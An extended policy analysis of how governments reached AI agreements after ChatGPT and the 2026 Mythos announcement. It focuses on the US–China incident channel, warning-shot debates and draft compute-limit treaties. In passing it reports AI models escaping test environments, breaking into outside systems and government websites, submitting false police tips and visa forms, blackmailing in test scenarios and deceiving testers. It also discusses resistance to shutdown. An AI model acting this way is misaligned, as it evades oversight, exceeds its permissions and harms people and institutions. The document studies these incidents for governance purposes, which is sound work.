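Since 2022, governments have reached agreements on AI fairly quickly after two events. In the first, the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. In the second, its rival Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding ways to break into computer systems. None of the quick agreements contains an enforceable obligation. The only treaty of the period grew out of work that began in 2019, before either event.

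### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million users about two months later. The release let politicians try a technology that most had only heard about, though it was not a disaster or a near miss. OpenAI released a stronger model in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

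The G7, a group of rich democracies, responded first because its leaders were already due to meet in Hiroshima. On 20 May they told their ministers to begin talks on AI, which became known as the Hiroshima process. On 30 October the leaders endorsed guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that build the most advanced systems. Both built on principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had adopted in May 2019.

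The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced in June 2023 that he would host a summit on AI safety. It opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by design or by accident, and that governments should work together to understand the danger. The same week, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body to test advanced models.

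### What the 2023 agreements require

The countries at Bletchley promised to study the risks of AI together and to meet again, but they did not limit any model or create a way to check what countries or companies were doing. The most lasting product was a regular scientific report on those risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Under the Hiroshima code, companies should test their models before and after release, protect them from theft and publish their limitations. A company that ignores the code faces no penalty. In February 2025 the OECD opened a system through which companies can report how they apply the code, but reporting is voluntary too.

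Neither safety institute could block a release. Both depended on companies for access, which OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute in August 2024.

The one binding text is a convention from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the European Union. Its members began studying the idea in 2019, and the drafting committee first met in April 2022, almost eight months before ChatGPT was released. The committee was due to finish by November 2023 but took until March 2024. The organisation adopted the convention that May, and the first governments, including the United States, signed it in September. ChatGPT may have drawn more attention to the work, but it does not seem to have sped it up.

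Governments that ratify the convention must make sure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more choice over how to deal with private companies. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. Like the nuclear accident conventions of 1986, it leaves out the military uses that governments most wanted to protect. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

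### Paris and New Delhi

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk at which they would consider a model too dangerous to develop or release. The next two summits put less emphasis on safety.

In Paris in February 2025, about 60 governments, including China's, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. The American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there. The British government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and said too little about national security. By the middle of the year, both countries had removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes.

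In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, the United States, China and dozens of other governments endorsed a voluntary declaration, much of it about spreading the benefits of AI. American officials evidently objected more to binding international rules than to joint statements.

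The summits therefore continued, but their demands on governments did not grow. The institutes did more to build on the 2023 agreements. When Mythos appeared, Britain already had a team able to test it. Within about a week, that team reported that the model had completed a simulated attack on a company's network without help in three of ten attempts.

### Mythos as a focusing event

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from general release and gave selected companies access so they could find and repair flaws in their own products. Within days, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of large American banks to discuss the danger.

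Mythos was a focusing event, as Chernobyl and the Cuban crisis were, but its harm was still hypothetical, and most people learned of the danger from Anthropic, the company that had built the model. Anthropic also decided when to announce it and how much to disclose. A skeptical government could dismiss the warning as advertising, although the British tests made that harder.

The danger also gave Washington and Beijing a common interest, since criminals with a similar model could attack either country. An analyst named Gupta told ICAS, a Washington institute that studies US–China relations, that recently released models had shown the potential for extreme cyber warfare. He thought the basic aim of the two countries' talks on AI was to keep such tools away from malicious third parties. He also expected China to want broader exchanges, including cooperation on technology, and the United States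 to want to limit them.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the month after the Mythos announcement, and agreed with Xi to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The last official dialogue had taken place in May 2024, under President Biden (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to hold it.

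The two governments followed the promise with a second announcement four months later. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that Bessent would lead the American side but that the dates, participants and agenda were still undecided. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators thought the Trump administration wanted to talk because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries on 17 July.

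Trade officials handled much of the work. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the trade teams already had a regular and fairly stable line of communication. The analysis described the 2024 talks as more a matter of diplomacy and scientific exchange, and predicted that the new dialogue would lean towards subjects such as export controls.

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on the incident channel that weekend. On Monday, Trump still had to decide whether to approve the channel, according to *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*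 (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026).

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced the dialogue and the channel in a fact sheet, and China confirmed them on 26 September.

The table applies the three measures of speed to both episodes. It treats the Mythos announcement as the shock in 2026.

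| | Hiroshima principles and code | Bletchley Declaration | Council of Europe convention | US–China dialogue and channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Mythos, 7 April 2026 |
| First serious proposal | May 2019, in the OECD principles | June 2023, for the summit | 2019 | November 2023 for a dialogue; no clear date for the channel |
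| Final talks | 20 May–30 October 2023 | June–November 2023 | April 2022–March 2024 | 20–25 September 2026 |
| Adoption or announcement | 30 October 2023 | 1 November 2023 | 17 May 2024 | 25 September 2026 |
| Preparation time | 4 years | Very little | Over 2 years | Nearly 3 years for the dialogue |
| Time since the shock | 11 months | 11 months | 17 months | 5½ months |
| Negotiating time | About 5 months | Under 5 months | About 2 years | Less than a week |
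| Binding | No | No | Yes, for states that ratify it, once in force | No binding terms published |

The figure of less than a week for the final talks is the least reliable in the table. The two governments had been preparing the dialogue since May, and officials may have discussed the channel privately before September. The governments also postponed the parts of the channel that usually take time to negotiate.

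### The channel compared with the 1963 hotline

The American announcement gives the channel one sentence, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026): the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost the same but uses "AI", although the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term.

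The 1963 hotline memorandum was short too, but engineers could build the link from its technical annex. The table compares the memorandum with what the two governments had made public about the AI channel by mid-November 2026.

| | Hotline memorandum, June 1963 | US–China AI channel, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Signed memorandum with a technical annex | One sentence in each government's summit announcement |
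| Who staffs it | Each government runs its own terminal and must keep it working | Nothing public |
| Who receives a message | The head of government | Nothing public |
| What triggers a message | An emergency, which the memorandum does not define | An AI incident, which neither government has defined |
| Duty to warn or reply | None | None published, though Bessent expects swift warnings |
| What is built | A telegraph circuit through four cities, with a radio circuit as backup | Nothing public |
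| Language and codes | Each side writes in its own language and supplies its own key tapes | Nothing public |
| Cost | Each side pays for set stretches of the line | Nothing public |
| In service | Ten weeks after signature | No date announced |

Leaving "incident" undefined matters more for AI than leaving "emergency" undefined did in 1963, because Kennedy and Khrushchev had just been through the kind of emergency they had in mind and each could judge for himself when the next one had begun. Officials have much less shared experience of AI incidents. Berkowitz writes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could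 mistake a technical fault for an attack.

EconoTimes also reports that during internal training and evaluation in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen records tied to individual patients. An American official with a working channel to Beijing would have found it hard to decide whether this was a serious incident, since it involved neither China nor any obvious damage. The case for sending a message would have been much stronger if a similar model had entered a Chinese government system, because the Chinese could have taken it for espionage.

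At first, only the AI company may know that its model has misbehaved, so a warning between governments depends on someone telling the government quickly. The 1963 hotline avoided this problem because the weapons and the terminals both belonged to the state. It is also unclear whether the trade officials who arranged the AI channel would run it. A message about a cyberattack might need to reach a security agency or the military within minutes.

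China and the United States also agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In the Chinese announcement, they promised to conclude it "as soon as possible", so it was also unfinished.

By the standards of 1963, the AI channel was not yet late. Like the Soviet acceptance of the hotline in April 1963, the September announcement came a little over five months after the shock and settled only the principle. The hotline text took another eleven weeks. For the AI channel, the same interval would end around 10 December 2026.

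### Whether the November dialogue took place

It is unclear whether the two governments held the AI dialogue due in November. China had promised the next exchange "in November", and the United States "by November". On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. As of 17 November neither government had announced a separate date, EconoTimes reported.

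The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The Korea Times had read the American commitment as a reference to that meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. The two governments kept their promise if the leaders' conversation counts as the exchange, but Bessent had described more detailed work. In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The presidents also had trade, Iran and energy to discuss, so an hour would not have been enough for that. China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing.

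The Shenzhen meeting produced one statement on AI. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would be far broader. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the new understanding extends that principle to conventional forces. Bessent did not explain what counts as a major operation or how either side could check the other.

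### Competition and coordination at Shenzhen

Trump agreed to the incident channel without accepting the case for wider rules. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. He had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump's position is consistent with Kratsios's speech to the Security Council. His administration is willing to make limited arrangements with one rival, but opposes giving an international body any authority over American companies.

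Xi used the Shenzhen summit to argue for coordination among many countries. He told the other leaders that they must unite to keep trade and technology development open, according to BNN Bloomberg's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). After the Washington summit, his foreign ministry had said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI and that China was ready to keep talking to the United States, Xinhua reported.

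Both positions reflect national interests. Open technology would help China, because American export controls restrict its access to the best AI chips. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls to cover chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When asked about that agreement, Mao said that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles in AI (Zeng, China News Service, 2026). American officials think they can gain more from their lead than from shared rules. Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

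### Whether either episode was driven by a crisis

The 2023 agreements were a response to sudden public attention. ChatGPT's release was hardly a crisis, since no government believed that it had narrowly escaped disaster. The G7 leaders and Sunak needed results from their meetings, and everyone could sign a non-binding text in time. The strongest argument for calling it a crisis is that the scientists' warnings frightened some officials, and that China and the United States would probably not have signed a statement about catastrophic harm a year earlier. That suggests that ChatGPT influenced governments' public statements, but few governments became more willing to accept binding law.

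The case that a crisis prompted agreement is stronger for 2026. The United States and China had held no official AI talks for two years, then agreed to resume them the month after Mythos appeared. Bessent, who had warned the banks in April, led the work on a channel for reporting incidents. Such a channel suits the danger that Mythos revealed, much as the hotline suited the problem of slow and confused messages in October 1962. The Washington agreement followed weeks of growing demands for stricter regulation from prominent people in politics and technology, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

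Several facts point the other way. Trump had announced his trip to Beijing after meeting Xi in South Korea in October 2025, more than five months before Mythos. The 2024 talks took place without a comparable scare. The presidents met three times between May and November 2026 and planned a fourth meeting in December, so officials had regular occasions to announce something. Unlike Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, Trump did not appear frightened, and in September 2026 he was still playing down the danger his Treasury secretary was trying to manage.

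Mythos probably moved AI incidents up the agenda of meetings that would have happened anyway. The best test would be the American and Chinese plans for the Beijing summit as they stood before 7 April. If those plans already included a dialogue on AI risks, Mythos did little more than add urgency. If they covered only trade, chips and Iran, the September agreement could reasonably count as a quick response to a shock, though it left most of its terms for later.

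## Would an AI shock push governments together or apart?

An AI shock would be most likely to bring the United States and China together if it frightened both governments and neither could blame the other. Few of the events people usually imagine would clearly meet both conditions, and several could persuade each government to build more powerful systems faster.

### Why some people expect a warning shot to help

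People who place their hopes in a warning shot think governments respond to events more than to forecasts. They argue that reports of AI models deceiving their testers are already public, but few officials act as if the danger were real, and that a sudden event could change this even if it revealed nothing new. One of their examples is Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Americans already knew about Soviet hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, but Congress greatly increased spending on science and education only after the launch.

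The more careful supporters use Kingdon's three streams of problems, policies and politics. A warning shot mainly affects the problem stream, so they expect it to produce an agreement only if officials already have proposals and political support. They also want someone ready to explain the event within about three days, because the first plausible interpretation tends to last. If the press blames one bad model or one careless company, people may never connect the event to AI in general.

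Events in the summer of 2026 gave this view some support. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform (Fortune, 2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, describes hundreds of AI agents coordinating on a message board to improve their results on a cybersecurity test. This incident and others that followed led top AI executives to call for slower development and stronger national and international rules. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

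### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect governments to waste it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if somebody built one with current methods. They argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, that governments are unprepared to use a warning shot.

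They reason that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to shut it down. A disaster that people survived would therefore come from a much weaker system, and governments could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the real danger was bad users and that the companies needed to build better defensive AI quickly.

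Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a large shock makes governments sensible. Before COVID-19, biosecurity experts worried about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous. Researchers still dispute whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares think that possibility should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, but in August 2025 the research was continuing largely unrestricted. They suspect a ban may now be harder because the subject has become more political.

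Their example of a shock that did lead to drastic action is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks, but some American officials already wanted to overthrow its government. Politicians could similarly use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them around the world were prepared beforehand. This fits Sarah Bidgood's finding that leaders who pursued arms control after a nuclear crisis had generally already believed in it.

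Both camps therefore want governments to prepare. Yudkowsky and Soares object to waiting because a clear warning may never come. Their argument applies less to modest agreements than to a ban. An accident involving a weak system would be poor evidence about superintelligence, but it could still persuade two governments to warn each other about the next one. That would be a modest agreement like the 1963 hotline, which did not reduce nuclear arsenals.

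### Eight criteria for a useful warning shot

Some researchers who favour halting frontier AI development have published eight criteria for judging in advance whether a warning shot would work. The event must be likely, early enough to act on, vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, and it must turn them against further AI development. A suitable policy must also be ready, but the researchers did not grade this criterion because it depends on preparation rather than on the event. They applied the other seven to pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks, and concluded that there may well be no warning shot that draws an adequate response.

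They use "adequate response" to mean restraints strong enough to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence, which is a much higher standard than a quick agreement. The response to the Cuban Missile Crisis would not meet that standard, because the crisis did not turn either government against nuclear weapons. Both kept building them after signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

Any single event also looks unlikely to meet so many criteria. Suppose an event has happened and has a 70 per cent chance of meeting each of the six remaining criteria, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. With ten such events, the chance that at least one meets all six is 1 − (1 − 0.7⁶)¹⁰, or about 71 per cent. This figure assumes that the events are independent of each other, which they probably would not be. If people get used to AI accidents, the tenth will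 surprise them less than the first did.

### Five kinds of shock

The table asks four simpler questions about events that might lead to an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The answers are rough judgements.

| Event | Would it be public? | Could people trace it to AI? | Would it frighten both governments? | Would it come early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Yes, if services fail | Often | Yes, if criminals did it | Probably |
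| AI-assisted pathogen | Yes | With difficulty | Yes | Doubtful |
| System resisting shutdown | Mostly if the company discloses it | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Military error | If outsiders see the results | Mainly from military records | Mostly if it involves both | Probably |
| Alarming test result, no harm | If the tester publishes it | Yes | Not so far | Yes |

People would quickly notice a cyberattack that cut off fuel, water or power. When criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company shut down its pipeline and drivers in the south-eastern United States queued for petrol. Investigators might be able to tell from the speed of an attack, or from an AI company's records, that the attackers had used AI. But governments would probably respond by strengthening their defences, often with more AI. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which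 AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software flaws, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Washington and Beijing both have reason to fear criminals with capable models. But if either suspected the other's hackers, the attack would become another dispute between them.

A pandemic would almost certainly frighten both governments, but it could be very hard to show that AI had contributed. The pathogen might not reveal how its makers learned to make it, and an AI company might not have kept the relevant conversations. The dispute over COVID-19's origin made it harder for governments to cooperate, and a suspected link to AI would give them another reason to accuse each other. Officials would also be busy with the emergency while AI development continued, and many people would want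 to use AI to find treatments.

If a system tried to stop people switching it off, nobody would doubt that AI was involved. Timing is the harder problem. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 some people thought the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the response "a collective shrug". The attempts were easy to dismiss because they were infrequent and the scenarios were contrived. According to Mills, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its closed test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs, and Anthropic stressed that those tests set tasks the model could not complete without escaping. A successful escape would be harder to dismiss, but might come too late. China could fear the same from its own models, or treat the escape as an American company's failure.

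In a military error, an AI system could misidentify a ship and lead one navy to fire on another's. Both governments would then want to explain themselves quickly, as Johnson did over the *Liberty* in 1967. Only the navy that fired might know whether software or a sailor had made the mistake, and it would have reasons to keep that secret. Commanders who relied on AI might also ask for a better system rather than limits on AI.

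An alarming test result gives the earliest warning but is also the easiest to ignore. Researchers at Anthropic found leading models taking harmful actions in invented scenarios that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. The company has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the blackmail tests. Yudkowsky and Soares object that AI companies usually retrain a model until bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. They contrast this with NASA, whose engineers identified the probable cause of the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967 and built a safer spacecraft.

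### How a shock could make the rivalry worse

Sputnik, which supporters of the warning-shot argument often cite, led to a race. The Soviet Union had shown what its rockets could do, and the United States tried to catch up. A sudden AI success in war could have the same effect. The losing side would want its own version, and the winner would have little reason to give up its advantage.

An AI shock that frightened both governments could also make war more likely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, an American research organisation, mostly concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks. Its contributors disagree about how dangerous the race is. James Fearon argues that even such systems would not let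 a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that beliefs matter as much as facts, because a government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain this ability might strike first.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster AI race would be more dangerous. Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks competition already leads companies to neglect safety and that hurrying would increase the risk of a catastrophe. If Kreps is right, a shock that revealed both countries' abilities might calm them. But her argument depends on openness, and a frightened government may become more secretive.

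Governments have sometimes hidden their scares, as Soviet commanders did with the false alarm of September 1983. In August 2026, soon after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins, the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Secret measures may make models safer at home, but Beijing cannot match them if it does not know about them.

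Washington has also responded to powerful models by restricting foreigners' access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, and the company temporarily withdrew both. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* describes the order and a test of Mythos on American government networks. Senator Mark Warner said a general had told him that the model broke into almost all the classified systems within hours. The test was authorised, and no official statement from the National Security Agency confirms the account. Warner used it to argue for faster testing of new models before release, but a Chinese official could just as reasonably conclude that China needed a model like Mythos.

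Blame would be especially hard to contain if nobody knew who was responsible. Mueller points out that the source of a cyberattack or sabotage might stay hidden. If a major AI data centre failed without explanation during a tense period, its owners might suspect a rival before ruling out an accident.

### What the incidents of 2026 have done

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites, some of them run by American government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms and getting around restrictions on data. The company judged the harm minimal and did not name the organisations.

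*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one model submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them. A model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a killing. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026).

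The same day, a new White House task force told all AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, and said this was "not optional". Until then the administration's approach had been voluntary, at least in name. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the directive a rare effort to exert more power over AI companies. The more serious break-ins of July had not led to such an order. One likely reason for the difference is that this time a model had misused the government's own forms. Curi and colleagues note that the task force did not explain how it would enforce the directive or punish a company that ignored it.

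The incidents support the claim that a small event can make a government act quickly. They also show that the warning may come late, because a government cannot warn Beijing about an incident that the company responsible has not noticed. The model submitted the first visa application in May, but Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January break-in that the company found in August, after an earlier search had missed it.

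Companies have mostly treated the incidents as problems with particular tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced its July cases to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. On 23 October Anthropic published a review of a British government test in which its Mythos 5 model exceeded the test's limits in about a fifth of runs, affecting real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access but no longer do so by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These repairs are sensible, but they need no agreement with another country, just as NORAD needed none for the separate test computer it introduced after the false alarms of 1979–80.

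More disclosures may not produce more alarm, because people could get used to them. Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic episodes in September, most with no known harm. Some of the testing was designed to make models misbehave. But regular disclosure would also give governments practice in deciding which incidents matter.

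The effect on relations with China is harder to find. The September agreement on an incident channel followed a summer of disclosures, but Trump and Xi had promised an AI dialogue before those began, so the incidents did not start the dialogue, though they may have influenced what it covered. The October disclosures led to an American directive within hours. More than five weeks later, public statements still did not explain what would happen after an alert on the US–China channel, according to EconoTimes. An incident that affected a Chinese government system would better test whether small events can move both governments.

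## What could an AI agreement made in weeks contain?

Within weeks of a shock, the United States and China could probably sign rules for warning each other about AI incidents and widen their existing pledge about nuclear weapons. They could also announce short, matching pauses in AI development. Binding limits on developing new models would take much longer, because nobody has yet built and tested the tools for checking compliance.

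Past quick agreements required governments to give up little they still valued, and most needed no inspectors. The table compares five possible AI measures on both points, from easiest to hardest. A training run is the long computation that produces a new model.

| Measure | Existing text | What a rival could see | What it could miss | What a government gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | One sentence from 2026; nuclear models from 1963 and 1971 | Warnings that arrive | Incidents nobody reports | Some secrecy |
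| Human control of nuclear launch | Pledge of November 2024 | Public statements | Software in command systems | Very little |
| Matched pauses | None needed | A large site switched off | Training elsewhere | Part of any lead |
| Limits on large training runs | Several drafts | Chip sales, large data centres, power use | Better algorithms, scattered sites, copied models | More powerful models |
| Ban on AI that improves itself | Research clauses in drafts | Hiring, publications, large experiments | Small experiments | Much AI research |

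### Warnings and the nuclear pledge

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents and some planned missile launches. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed a similar agreement for AI. In one of its examples, China learns that an AI system built in a third country is gathering money on stock markets and trying to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington might have only minutes to respond together.

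The incident channel announced in September 2026 was still a plan on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. The two governments could start using it without building anything because, as Ruhl points out, they could agree to discuss AI incidents on the lines that already connect their leaders and defence ministries. Negotiators would mainly need a short list of incidents that require a message, such as a model running outside its developer's control or a military system malfunctioning near the other side's forces.

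Ruhl also suggests that each country notify the other of major training runs. That would be harder to agree on, because the rival country would learn when a company was working on its most valuable product.

Outsiders cannot verify Biden and Xi's 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. Satellite images don't show the software in a command centre, and a government could change it after an inspector left. But leaders have strong reasons of their own to stop a machine from starting a nuclear war, so the pledge is worth keeping even if the other side cheats.

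After a shock, the two countries could quickly invite Russia and other nuclear powers to join the pledge, which was not among the four points of the three-way declaration at Shenzhen. They would probably avoid defining human control. An officer with two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is only formally in control, and neither military would want to describe its launch procedures to the other.

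### Matched pauses

In a matched pause, one president would stop some AI training at home and invite the other to do the same, as Bush did with short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. But Bush mostly gave up weapons his commanders no longer wanted, while a country that stops training could lose part of its lead.

A short pause might not set the United States back much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, a 90-day pause that China ignored would erase about half the American lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the same situation and finds that catching up would take 12 months. A country six months behind makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader,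 and it has less and less to learn once the leader stops. Gan's figures describe an illustrative scenario and are not measurements.

It would be hard to confirm that the other side had paused training, because a data centre serving customers uses a lot of electricity even when it isn't training a new model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Classifiers that also used data on network traffic and chip activity identified training with 95 per cent accuracy, but a rival could use them only with access to the data centre's own records.

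A government could make its pause more believable by switching off a whole site, since satellites can detect the heat from a large data centre. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes powering down chips in front of a rival's inspectors as a last resort, because the owner also loses the income from running existing models. Such a shutdown would serve the same purpose as the B-52s that the US Air Force displayed to Russian satellites, but it would not prove that the company had stopped training elsewhere.

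Long pauses are also harder to enforce because companies keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, so a country that secretly resumes work needs less and less time to reach the level at which both stopped. For the country that starts behind, that time falls from 12 months at the beginning of the pause to 5.7 months two years later. The other side then has less time to notice and respond, so it needs more monitoring to deter cheating. After 18.9 months in Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring costs more than at least one country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start.

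Gan applies this test to Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a pause from 2035 to 2040. A five-year pause would require much cheaper monitoring or some limit on new chips. A pause of a few months after a shock would largely avoid the problem.

### The drafts that already exist

The most complete draft treaty is the one by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. They measure training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Their draft has fifteen articles with these main rules:

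- No country may allow a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs of more than 10²² operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, must be in a declared and monitored facility.
- Countries must ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect.
- As a last resort, a country may sabotage or attack facilities being used to develop superintelligence.

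The limit of 10²⁴ operations is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as many. Other drafts would allow far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which specify a limit. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, so negotiators would have several texts to borrow from but no agreed number.

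Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses and leave many technical matters to unwritten annexes. The annexes would define an AI chip, list the equipment used to make one, and describe how inspectors would monitor factories and training runs. Negotiators would also have to deal with Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants even though Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

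The drafts also contain little about how limits would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set out the conditions for ending the whole agreement. Governments may care more about such conditions with AI, because they expect large benefits from developing it later. Finke recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits.

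Finke's plan would also allow a country to withdraw. It sets the notice period at four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. Scher and colleagues would require a year. Their withdrawal clause repeats the Partial Test Ban Treaty's phrase about "extraordinary events", but also requires a country that leaves to hand over or destroy its larger groups of chips. Such a clause would be far harder to settle than the test ban's withdrawal clause, which Harriman and Gromyko spent five days on.

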